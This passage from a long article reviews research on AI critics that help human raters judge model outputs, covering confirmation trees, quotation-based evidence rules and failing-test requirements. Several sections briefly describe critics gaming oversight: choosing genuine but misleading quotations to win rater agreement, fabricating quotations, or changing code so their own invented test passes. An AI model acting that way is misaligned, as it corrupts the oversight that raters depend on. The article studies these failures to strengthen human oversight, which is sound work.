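Under these assumptions, the gain from a correct critic and the loss from a wrong one are both *h*·(1 − *h*), or 18.75 points here. The tree therefore beats a single rater whenever the critic is right more than 50% of the time, whatever the value of *h*. With these raters, though, the tree is less accurate than the critic alone once the critic is more than 90% accurate.

Developers can also choose which errors the tree makes by adjusting how strict the critic is. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) make this point about AI classifiers in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. If the critic votes "incorrect" on everything, an output passes only when both raters approve it, and if the critic never objects, an output fails only when both raters reject it. Between these extremes, a stricter critic leads to fewer missed flaws but more false alarms.

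### When rater and critic make the same mistakes

Real errors are seldom independent, because some items are hard for everyone. If raters and the critic keep the same overall accuracies, but raters are right on 81.25% of the items the critic gets right and only 50% of those it gets wrong, the tree's overall accuracy falls from 86.25% to 82.2%. On the items where the critic is wrong, the tree's accuracy falls from 56.25% to 25%, because two raters who are each right half the time are both right on a quarter of items. Raters and the critic also agree more often, so tie-breaks fall from 35% of items to 25% even though the tree is less accurate.

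*The hybrid confirmation tree* tested the design on six existing datasets covering skin cancer, deepfakes, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest. The tree beat a majority vote of three people on all six, by 2 to 10 points, and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. People's judgments were usually more similar to each other's than to the machine's, which partly explains why replacing one person's vote with the machine's helped. But the tree was less accurate than the machine alone on every dataset.

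*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measured how much human and model errors overlap in judgments about AI safety, in areas such as deceptive alignment and bias. Panels of three people were right on 62.5% of items and an AI model on 65.3%. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two different models. This is a reason to use a person rather than another model as the tie-breaker. The panel, the model or both were right on 78% to 79% of items, but methods that chose between their answers were only slightly more accurate overall than the better of the two alone.

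### Ten old datasets, recombined

*Beyond AI advice* compares the tree with the usual practice of showing people the AI's judgment. It uses ten datasets containing over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. They diagnosed skin lesions or growths in colonoscopy videos, classified beer and book reviews as positive or negative, or tried to identify fake hotel reviews, deepfakes, false headlines and offenders who would be rearrested. The AI's advice was usually a label or a probability.

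Berger and colleagues tested the tree by calculation, not with live raters. For each case, they combined the AI's judgment with every possible pair of judgments by people who had not seen it, and calculated how often the tree would have been right. They compared this with the accuracy of people who had seen the AI's advice. The tree did better in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, and by 4.45 points when they pooled the data. It needed a tie-break in 22% to 49% of cases according to the main results, though the paper's table puts the lowest rate at 20%.

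When the AI was wrong, however, the tree's accuracy was 11.9 points lower than that of people who saw the advice, and 17.2 points lower than that of people working alone. It came out ahead overall because the AI was right on 77% of cases, and on those the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advised people. The difference arose where the first person and the AI disagreed:

| When person and AI disagreed | Tie-breaker in the tree | Person shown the advice |
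|---|---|---|
| Sided with the AI when it was right | 71% | 34% |
| Rejected the AI's judgment when it was wrong | 47% | 80% |

In about 210 of every 1,000 cases, the AI was right and the first person was wrong. The tree got about 78 more of these right than advised people did. In another 130 cases, the AI was wrong and the first person was right, and the tree got about 43 fewer of these right than advised people did. The net gain from these figures is 35 cases, somewhat below the pooled estimate, because the rates are rounded averages across very different datasets.

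This is a poor result for a developer who mainly wants to stop raters from following a mistaken critic. Advised people lost about 5 points of accuracy to the AI's mistakes, and the tree lost 17. The AI's errors still reached the tree's final verdict, even though the raters did not see the AI's judgment. The tie-breakers' accuracy also suggests shared errors. They were right 71% of the time when the AI was right and 47% when it was wrong, but these rates would be equal if the errors were independent. In the Python example, a second rater who skims the code may expect the familiar bug at zero and "find" it without having read the critique.

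The design of the original experiments may have made the advised people look unusually stubborn. In three of the datasets, they answered, saw the advice and could then revise, so the tree was being compared with a blind-then-revise procedure. In three others, they had judged the same cases in an earlier round. Like the veterinary radiologists, they may have held on to their first answers. For the other four datasets, the researchers had to infer how often people followed advice by comparing separate groups.

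### Telling good advice from bad

*Beyond AI advice* explains the result with signal detection theory, a framework for measuring how well people distinguish a signal from noise. Here the signal is correct AI advice. The model considers only cases where the person and the AI disagree, and uses two rates: how often people follow the AI when it is right (*H*) and how often they follow it when it is wrong (*F*). The paper calls *F* the "false alarm rate", which has nothing to do with a critic's false alarms. From these it calculates

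*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. A higher *d′* means that people are better at telling right advice from wrong. A positive *c* means that they tend to reject advice whatever its quality, and a negative *c* that they tend to accept it.

Berger and colleagues conclude that advised people discriminated too poorly and also took too little advice. Their pooled rates suggest that taking too little advice accounts for most of the difference. For advised people, *H* is 34% and *F* is 20%, which gives a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of 0.63. Counting the tie-breakers as having followed or rejected the AI gives an *H* of 71% and an *F* of 53%, for a *d′* of 0.48 and a *c* of −0.31. By this rough calculation, the tree was barely better than advised people at separating right AI judgments from wrong ones, and mostly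 sided with the AI more often. That helps when the AI is right on 77% of cases, but it would hurt with a critic that raises many false alarms.

The model correctly predicted whether the tree or advised people would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons. In 16 of these, people also saw an explanation or extra information from the AI, such as highlighted words or similar examples. The tree was more accurate in 11 of those 16, about equal in two and worse in three. All three were in the task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time and a tie-breaker was little better than chance. The tree therefore works least well where raters can't judge the work themselves, which is also where they most need a critic.

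The tree's performance depends heavily on the tie-breaker. With a tie-breaker from the most accurate third of people, the tree beat showing the advice by 6 to 17 points, depending on the first person's skill. With one from the least accurate third, it did 1 to 3 points worse. The researchers ranked people by the same unaided judgments they used in the tree, so these figures probably overstate the value of a strong tie-breaker. Still, reserving the best raters for disagreements makes sense, since they would see only a minority of items.

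### What happens to the critique

None of these datasets include written critiques of AI outputs. The closest is the headline experiment, in which people read fact-checking text by ChatGPT. The tree's estimated advantage there was 3 points, with an uncertainty range from about 4 points worse to 10 points better.

The omission matters because a rater can learn from a critique, for example that the function returns its entries in the wrong order, which the rater can check in seconds but might never have noticed alone. The tree counts that finding only as a vote of "incorrect", so if both raters overlook the order, they outvote a critic that was right. In OpenAI's experiment with deliberately flawed summaries, a rater with critiques found the flaw 45% of the time. If two unaided raters each had an independent 27% chance of finding it, at least one would do so 47% of the time. The tree would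 then do about as well as one assisted rater but need 1.73 ratings per summary, and it would do worse if raters tended to miss the same flaws.

When a critique is reduced to a vote in the form of a score, the developer also has to decide how close the rater's and critic's scores must be to count as agreement, such as whether a 6 and a 5 agree on a seven-point scale. A wide tolerance lets more of the critic's errors through, and a narrow one sends more items to the second rater.

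One compromise is to let only the tie-breaker read the critique. The first rating stays blind, and no one reads the critique when the first rater and the critic agree that an output is sound. But a tie-breaker who knows only the critic's overall accuracy will trust it too much, because the critic is right less often on the items that reach the tie-breaker. In the worked example with independent errors, the critic is right on 80% of all items but on only 57% of those that reach the tie-breaker (0.20 out of 0.35). In the ten datasets, the corresponding figures were 77% and roughly 62%.

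The tie-breakers in *Beyond AI advice* were all blind, so the study can't show whether reading the critique would help them. A sensible trial would have them record a blind verdict, then read the critique and decide again. It should also mix disputed items with ordinary ones, because raters who receive only disputed items would know that somebody had judged each output flawed. Tie-breakers in the recombined data didn't know they were settling a dispute.

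### When the AI should decide alone

The tree requires a person to judge every item. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky ask when a person should judge an item at all, and whether that person should see the AI's view. Participants in their online experiment decided whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false, and could search the web. The advice was GPT-4o's probability that the statement was true, with no critique or reasons. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so that about 80% of the statements given a probability of 80% were true.

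In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's stated probability for each one. The researchers used the results to estimate *V*(*x*), people's accuracy when that probability is *x*. An AI that decides alone is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Automating the decision improves accuracy wherever *V*(*x*) is lower than that, which was the case when the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%. Between those values, people were more accurate than the AI alone. For example, when the AI gave 50%, they were right 62% of the time.

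In the second stage, a new group tried several policies derived from these estimates:

| Who decides | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | None |
| AI when confident; otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI when confident; otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

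Dividing the work between people and the AI was better than having people make every decision, even with the AI's help. Once the AI handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability on the others made no detectable difference, partly because a probability near 50% gives them very little information. A critique of an uncertain case could be much more useful.

People who saw the AI's probability erred mostly by trusting their own judgment too much. Of the statements they called certainly false in the first stage, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight people gave the AI would add only 0.1 points. By contrast, the professional radiologists who gave AI predictions too little weight judged the strength of their own evidence about right. A protocol that makes raters more suspicious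 of the critic would probably not help either group.

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that a statistical model combining each person's stated probability with the AI's could reach 75.3% accuracy, hardly better than the best policy in the table. They conclude that collecting human judgments first would add little. This challenges the tree but doesn't test it directly, because the people had already seen the AI's probability when they gave theirs, and the calculation had no second rater to settle disagreements.

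Automation also leaves the AI's confident mistakes uncorrected. If the critic is confidently wrong about the list function, it would reject the code without anyone looking at it. The policy depends on the critic's confidence being well calibrated, which the researchers could check against tens of thousands of labelled statements. A developer has no such labels for a new kind of output, and the critic's confidence may be a poor guide to which items need a rater.

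People can add less when the model is better. Agarwal and colleagues project that GPT-5.6 Sol with web search would be right on 86.4% of statements alone, while the best division of labour between people and the AI would be right on 86.7%, with people deciding about one statement in seven. If people made every decision after seeing the AI's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The projection assumes that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. The reference labels are also a limitation at this level of accuracy. When the researchers checked 20 of the new model's apparent errors, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels.

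## Requiring the critic to show evidence the rater can check

An evidence rule lets the rater read the critique, but requires the critic to support every flaw it alleges with something the rater can inspect, such as a passage in the output, a verbatim quotation from a source, or a line in a document that the output contradicts. Because raters see the critique, they can learn from it, which they can't do when it counts only as a vote.

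Under this rule, the critic of the list function would have to quote the line it blames, `items[-n:]`. The rater finds that line, sees that the line above it handles zero, and rejects the claim. The quotation saves little work in a function this short, but in a file of several hundred lines, a rater told only that "the function mishandles zero" may have to search for the relevant code, and may decide to believe the critic instead.

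### From a critique to a list of checkable claims

To apply the rule, a developer has the critic list each alleged flaw separately. If a critique objects to both the handling of zero and the order of the entries, and only the second objection is right, the rater can then accept the second and reject the first. A program searches the output or source for each item's quotation and removes the item if the quotation isn't there. The interface also hides the critic's score and overall verdict to limit anchoring.

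*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind that Google DeepMind built to check the facts in single sentences. A version of the Gemini 1.5 Pro model splits a sentence into factual claims, searches the web and selects quotations from the results. It then explains how the quotations bear on each claim, and judges each claim and the whole sentence. A program rejects any attempt in which a claim cites no evidence or a quotation doesn't match the search results word for word. The model made 50 attempts per sentence, and an average of 33 passed. Because the parts of the output are separate, the researchers could show raters only the quotations.

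A looser version only instructs the critic to quote. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write critiques of short answers to questions about climate change. For qualities such as accuracy and completeness, they gave GPT-4 paragraphs from Wikipedia and told it to quote them verbatim to support any disagreement. They also wrote 30 examples that each contained a particular flaw. The majority of three raters caught 77% of these flaws with the critiques and 60% without them, a difference of about five examples.

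Like OpenAI's test with deliberately flawed summaries, this one can't show how critiques affect ratings of sound answers. Bulian and colleagues warn that a model may convince raters of flaws that don't exist. They also didn't test critiques without quotations, so their results don't show how much the quotations contributed.

### Checking has to be easier than judging

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Its main example is a maze. If an AI says only that a way through exists, a person has to trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall. Some hard mathematical problems are also easier to check than to solve. Colouring a network with three colours so that no two connected points match can take an enormous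 search, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once.

Advice that people can check is useful even when it is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that identifies 10% of images correctly and a person who identifies 50% alone but can always tell when the AI is right. The person follows the AI when it is right and works alone otherwise, which raises their accuracy to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50, or 55%. In the earlier formula, perfect checking reduces the loss *l* to zero, so the break-even share is also zero.

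Fok and Weld also sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the AI's explanation let people verify its answer. In the five tasks where it did, people working with the AI beat both the AI alone and people alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did so when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence. However, Fok and Weld already knew the results when they sorted the explanations, and whether an explanation counts as verifiable is partly a matter of judgment.

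Evidence saves a rater the most work when the critic is right. Once the rater confirms one serious flaw, they know that the output is flawed. If they refute a false alarm instead, they still have to judge everything else in the output. Similarly, a route that crosses a wall is wrong, but it doesn't prove that the maze has no exit.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments, with 731 participants, on how the effort of checking an AI's advice affects people's reliance on it. In most of them, participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, and the researchers measured how often people accepted its wrong recommendations. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong,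 that route passed through a wall.

The highlighted route made no detectable difference in 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 mazes, but in 50 by 50 mazes, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong exits. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh effort against reward, and check the AI when checking is much less work than solving the maze. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

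The presentation of the evidence mattered too. Participants who read the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") accepted wrong exits about as often as people who saw no route. When the highlighting turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw this version. In a critique of a document, a link that opens at the highlighted sentence is closer to the drawn route than a reference to "the second paragraph of section 4", which is like the list of directions.

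However, the mazes make the method look better than it is, because every wrong answer had a visible fault. In other tasks, a mistaken critic can offer a real quotation and a plausible argument, and the rater may find no obvious fault in either.

### Sources compared with explanations of them

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared the effects of reading sources and reading an AI's account of them. Eighty online workers each judged 20 claims written by other people to fool fact-checkers. One group saw only the claims. A second group also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and a third saw a true-or-false verdict from GPT-3.5 with an explanation based on those passages. A fourth group saw both the passages and the explanation. The last group saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

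The verdict in the single explanation was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how accurate each group was on the claims where that verdict was right and where it was wrong:

| What people saw | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

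People were about equally accurate overall with the passages (73%) and the explanation (74%), but only the explanation made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. The explanation was also much quicker to read, taking about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. People who had both still seemed to be influenced by the explanation's mistakes, although with 16 people in each group the smaller differences are uncertain. Giving people explanations for both sides removed the over-reliance but also much of the benefit.

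Some participants found explanations convincing because the explanations quoted the passages, even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. When GPT-3.5 was asked to defend a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre, it wrote that he ranked third in career wins according to Wikipedia, but he ranks fifth. A program searching the passages for those words would not have found them.

The program could not have caught a bad inference from a correct quotation. In another case, GPT-3.5 cited facts that supported a true claim about the burial of the American judge Charles Evans Hughes, but called the claim false. Contradictions like this were the most common reason people gave for rejecting a wrong explanation. They may be a less dependable clue with newer models, whose mistakes are likely to be more coherent.

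### Ten ways to present the same fact-check

In Google DeepMind's experiment, Jain and colleagues separately tested the parts of an explanation that Si and colleagues had tested together. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict was the reference label. The AI fact-checker alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences. In a first wave of the study, individual online workers without assistance were right on 75.1%.

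For the second wave, the researchers divided workers from the same pool into ten groups of about 72. One group had no help. Another saw the AI's search results, and a third saw those results with the quotations the AI had selected. Six groups saw combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw a "debate" between two full fact-checks that argued for opposite verdicts.

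The main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. The researchers measured confidence as the share of the AI's valid attempts that reached the same verdict, and on these sentences it was 62% or lower. The AI was right on only 60.5% of them. Raters' accuracy was as follows:

| What raters saw | All 280 | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
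| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% can be calculated from the other two figures in its row. Jain and colleagues also give 69.3% as the unassisted accuracy, but only 67.3% is consistent with the figures for when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

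The quotations raised accuracy by eight points when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. The AI was wrong on only about 110 of these sentences, so the experiment could have missed a loss of a few points. Search results without selected quotations did not help. The debate group did not over-rely on the AI, but it gained nothing. These raters had twice as much text to read as any other group and may have ignored it. The model also had not been trained to argue for both sides.

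Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were even more accurate when it was right, but much less accurate when it was wrong. Adding its confidence did not prevent this over-reliance, even though the confidence figures were low and fairly well calibrated. Showing verdicts and confidence without reasoning also made raters less accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong. Neither verdicts alone nor reasoning without verdicts reliably affected accuracy on those sentences.

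The harm from combining reasoning with verdicts is the best supported of these results. The overall gain from the quotations is less certain because the researchers compared nine kinds of assistance with the same unassisted group. Assuming independent comparisons, there would be a nearly one-in-five chance of at least one difference that large even if none of the nine worked. The quotations did reliably better than the debate and verdicts with confidence, but not reliably better than the other kinds of assistance.

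Withholding the verdict also doesn't always give the most accurate ratings, and the case for it is strongest on items where the AI is least reliable. Showing reasoning and verdicts had a gain *g* of about 15 points and a loss *l* of about 16, so it helps overall if the AI is right on more than about 53% of items. If these effects stayed the same, it would beat showing quotations alone once the AI was right on a little over 70% of items. Jain and colleagues report that some of the fuller kinds of assistance worked better than quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident.

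The researchers also repeated three of the conditions, offering an extra hour's pay to raters who got at least 80% of their sentences right. On sentences the AI had got wrong, unassisted raters' accuracy rose from 61% to 67%. The bonus did not reduce over-reliance among raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts. This differs from the maze result, perhaps because extra effort is enough to trace a path but not always to judge a source. With the bonus, the quotations' advantage over no assistance shrank from 6 points to 3.5, which could be chance.

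### Routing by confidence, and what practice changed

The low-confidence sentences were also the ones where people could improve on the AI. On these 280 sentences, a majority vote of the first wave's unassisted raters was right 71.3% of the time, about 11 points better than the AI. Using the raters' votes on these sentences and the AI's verdicts on the rest brought accuracy on the full set to 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. When raters in a later round saw the search results and quotations, the combination reached 91.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences they then scored, so both combined figures are probably somewhat too high.

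The increase from 89.3% to 91.3% also overstates how much the quotations helped. The researchers compared the assisted raters with unassisted raters from the first wave, and the assisted round was open to people who had already taken part. In a third wave, they tested practised raters with and without assistance at the same time. The combination reached 90.5% when raters saw the quotations and 90.3% when they had no help, so most of the earlier two-point gain may have come from practice.

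By the third wave, unassisted raters were right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%, and seeing the quotations no longer reliably improved accuracy. Raters who saw the full fact-check, with verdicts and confidence figures, were right on 70.0%, about four points lower than unassisted raters. The full fact-check without confidence figures made no reliable difference. A display that helps new raters could later make them less accurate, so a developer who tests a critic on new raters would need to test it again as they gain experience.

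### Matters of taste

The evidence rule suits factual claims better than questions such as whether an essay is engaging or an idea is promising. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied both kinds of judgment in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a field experiment with MIT Solve, which funds social ventures. In the experiment, 228 people screened 48 real entries to a health competition, with a limit of two and a half minutes per entry. Each screener worked in two of three conditions: without AI advice, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, or with the recommendation and a written rationale.

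Three of the five criteria were factual, such as whether the venture had at least a prototype. The other two called for judgment, such as whether an entry was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on a factual criterion, seeing the rationale did not significantly change how often screeners followed the advice. On the judgment criteria, screeners followed such advice 12 percentage points more often when they saw the rationale. The effect was similar for experts and non-experts, whom the researchers distinguished by whether they had ties to MIT Solve.

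The experiment had no reference labels, so the extra agreement may have been over-reliance or a sensible response to good arguments. Still, the rationale had the most influence where screeners had the least to check it against, which is a reason to be wary of critiques of style or quality. Screeners who clicked around the interface more were more likely to overrule GPT-4 when it failed an entry on factual grounds, especially if they saw a rationale. They may have clicked more because they already doubted the advice, so this doesn't show that closer inspection changed their minds.

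For matters of taste, a critic can still quote the passage it criticizes and the rating guideline that the passage supposedly breaks. The rater can confirm that both exist, but still has to decide whether the passage breaks the guideline. If the critic can't cite a guideline, a written rationale makes the critique more persuasive without giving the rater anything to verify.

### Omissions

When the output omits something, the critic has no passage to quote, but it can sometimes quote the requirement instead. For example, if a user asked for an error message whenever *n* is negative and the function has none, the critic can quote that request, and the rater can look for code that meets it. This takes seconds in a short function, but checking that a long report never mentions a side effect of a drug may require reading the whole report.

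Raters can also find it hard to judge a claim that something is absent. Si and colleagues describe a participant who was checking a false claim that the Bee Gees had toured eleven times. The participant saw both the passages and an explanation in which GPT-3.5 correctly pointed out that the passages listed only nine tours. The participant noticed only a couple of them and still judged the claim true.

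When nobody has written the requirement down, a quotation check can mislead, because an answer can have a supporting quotation for every point by leaving out everything difficult. Bulian and colleagues had people compare the key points of GPT-4's climate answers with paragraphs from Wikipedia. The lowest completeness ratings among answers whose key points were fully supported were lower than those among answers with partial or no support.

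The rule also doesn't help the rater find flaws that the critic never reports, and confirming a list of well-documented small faults may leave the rater less time to look for those unreported flaws.

### Genuine quotations that mislead

The program can confirm that a quotation exists, but not that it is relevant or that the critic has left out nothing important. The false alarm about the list function passes the program's check because the line it quotes is in the code. If the line that handles zero were in another file, the quotation would look like good evidence of a bug.

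Fok and Weld illustrate the same problem with a film review that an AI misclassifies as positive. The AI highlights the reviewer's genuine praise for the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. A reader who checks only the highlighted words would agree with the AI.

An accurate quotation can also mislead if the search missed relevant evidence. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the ten passages contained all the evidence needed for 81.5% of the claims. GPT-3.5's verdicts were right 80% of the time when the evidence was complete and 68% when it wasn't. In Bulian and colleagues' comparison, the Wikipedia paragraphs fully or partly supported only 67% of the key points.

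Even when raters can't see the AI's verdict, it may still influence which evidence they see. In the Google DeepMind study, the displayed quotations always came from an attempt that agreed with the AI's majority verdict. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations were no less accurate when the AI was wrong, so the selection does not seem to have misled them much. But the developers had trained that model to look for evidence both for and against each claim. A critic rewarded during training for winning raters' agreement could learn to choose real but misleading quotations.

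Developers could show the text around each quotation, or require the critic to quote the strongest evidence against its own claim. None of these experiments tested either safeguard, and both give the rater more to read. The rater can check some claims about code more quickly by running it, for example by setting *n* to zero and seeing whether the function returns the whole list.

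## Requiring a failure that can be reproduced

For code, a developer can set a stricter rule than the quotation check. A critique counts only if it comes with an input, test or counterexample that makes the code fail when someone runs it. This rule would exclude the false alarm about the list function, which passed the quotation check.

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) defines a counterexample in a way that covers both code and mathematics. A claim is that every input meeting conditions *H* also satisfies a proposition *P*, and a counterexample is an input that meets *H* but makes *P* false. Suppose an AI's answer claims that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n* from 0 upwards. The critic proposes *n* = 40, and a program confirms that the result, 1,681, is 41 × 41. If the answer had made the claim only for *n* below 40, the program would print the same result, but *n*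 = 40 would not be a counterexample because it does not meet the condition.

To check code, the critic turns each alleged flaw into a test, a short program that calls the code with a chosen input and compares the result with a required one. The test runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage. If the test passes, the system drops the critique. If it fails, the rater sees the input and both results, and decides only whether the user's request calls for the required result.

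The developer's system has to run the test itself, because the critic may be wrong about what the test does. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, warns that AI-written vulnerability reports may include a proof of concept (code meant to demonstrate the flaw) that only looks convincing.

### One function and three tests

Suppose again that the user wanted the newest entries first and the function, here called `last`, returns them oldest first. The critic makes three claims and tests each on the list `[1, 2, 3]`, where 3 is the newest entry:

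| Critic's claim | Result the test requires | Actual result | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the whole list when *n* is zero | `last(items, 0)` gives `[]` | `[]` | The test passes and the system drops the claim |
| Accepts an *n* longer than the list | `last(items, 5)` raises an error | `[1, 2, 3]` | The test fails, but the rater should reject the claim |
| Returns entries in the wrong order | `last(items, 2)` gives `[3, 2]` | `[2, 3]` | The test fails and the rater should accept the claim |

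The second claim is a false alarm that running the test does not catch. The user never asked for an error when the list is too short, so the critic tested a requirement it made up.

Developers can also run each test on a corrected version of the code. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), which turns human reviewers' comments into tests, requires each test to fail before the fix and pass after it. This catches tests that no code could pass, such as one with a typing error. It would not catch the second false alarm, because the critic could "correct" the function by adding the error, and its test would then pass.

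### How often a failing test reveals a bug

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had an AI agent look for bugs in 100 Python packages by testing properties, which are rules that should hold for every valid input. For example, decoding an encoded file should give back the original. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, inferred properties from the code and its documentation, wrote and ran tests, and discarded failures it considered false alarms. It then wrote 984 bug reports in a format that included a short script to reproduce the failure.

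Two of the researchers graded 50 of the reports, drawn from the top-scoring 80% in an automated screening. They eventually agreed that 56% described valid bugs and that 32% were worth reporting to the packages' maintainers. The other 44% were false alarms, despite the agent's own checks. The graders' initial agreement was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which suggests that the one question this rule leaves to the rater can be hard even for experts.

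Many such questions depend on what the programmer intended. For example, the agent reported that one package's Easter function sometimes returned a date that was not a Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function also handles a different calendar, though they agreed it was confusing.

Newer models have not removed the need for this judgment. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) ran an agent of this kind with Claude Opus 5 and reported 180 bugs. Developers have confirmed at least 109, including 44 that someone else had already reported. Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs, which are faults under almost any specification. Judging the other 156 required knowing what the code should have done.

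*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes tests to fail on a proposed code change and pass on the previous version. The team contacted 41 engineers about the most promising failures. Eight failures were real bugs (one passage gives seven), and four of those would have caused serious failures in production. Four out of five were false alarms, even though people had already screened them. Typical causes included simulated components that the AI had set up wrongly and tests that required a particular order of entries where the order did not matter.

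The false alarms took little time to dismiss because the team described to engineers how the code's behaviour had changed and asked whether the change was intended, rather than asking them to read the tests. Engineers said that dismissing a false alarm took only a few minutes. Becker and colleagues note that this question is quick to answer if an expression has changed from true to false, but can take orders of magnitude longer if the order of entries in a large data structure has changed.

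A developer could ask raters the same kind of question, but raters would have only the user's request to go on, while Meta's engineers had just written the code and knew what they meant it to do. The study also relied on the engineers' answers to decide which failures were real, so it can't show how many real bugs they dismissed.

Even a real bug may matter very little. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had coding agents search 20 software projects and compared their findings with 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. At most 8.1% of any model's findings matched one of those bugs. Yet a panel of AI judges, instructed to demonstrate each alleged bug on a realistic input, considered 85% of a sample of findings valid, and a person who graded some of them mostly agreed. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds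 of the valid bugs would remain unfixed for at least a decade.

A rater who accepts that a test expresses a real requirement still has to decide how much the failure should lower the score. Otherwise, a critic could bring down a good answer's score by reporting ten minor failures that can be reproduced.

### Tests that reject correct code

Tests written by people fail correct code too. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, each with tests that check whether a model's solution is correct. Three experts had reviewed each problem before it entered the set. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems for OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company's o3 model had not solved these problems consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that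 reject correct solutions, though in its detailed account it attributes some of the trouble to the problem descriptions.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced details of one solution. For example, the tests for one problem import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for something that wasn't in the description. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also check fixes for two other faults.

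OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for tests in general. But even if every other problem in the set were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be flawed. A critic that writes tests for one specific output can see the function names in that output, so it should make the first kind of mistake less often. The second kind is the same mistake as demanding an error when *n* is too large.

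OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests so weak that incomplete solutions pass. The engineers who reviewed the tasks chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the whole set, compared with 4.1% for OpenAI's AI-assisted review.

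The system discards a correct critique if the critic writes a weak test for it. Suppose the critic correctly identifies that the list function returns entries in the wrong order, but tests it with *n* = 1. A list with one entry has only one possible order, so the test passes and the rater never sees the critique.

### When a critique is worth checking

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that comments on proposed code changes and can search the whole codebase and run code. With both abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, but the comparison does not separate the effect of running code from that of seeing more of it. The paper does not describe a rule that every comment needs a failing test.

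The team chose to miss some flaws in return for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a noisy reviewer. It wants comments that maximise

*P*(correct) × *C*(saved) − *C*(checking) − *P*(incorrect) × *C*(false alarm)

where each *C* is a cost. A comment is worth showing if the result is positive, which means that

*P*(correct) > [*C*(checking) + *C*(false alarm)] / [*C*(saved) + *C*(false alarm)]

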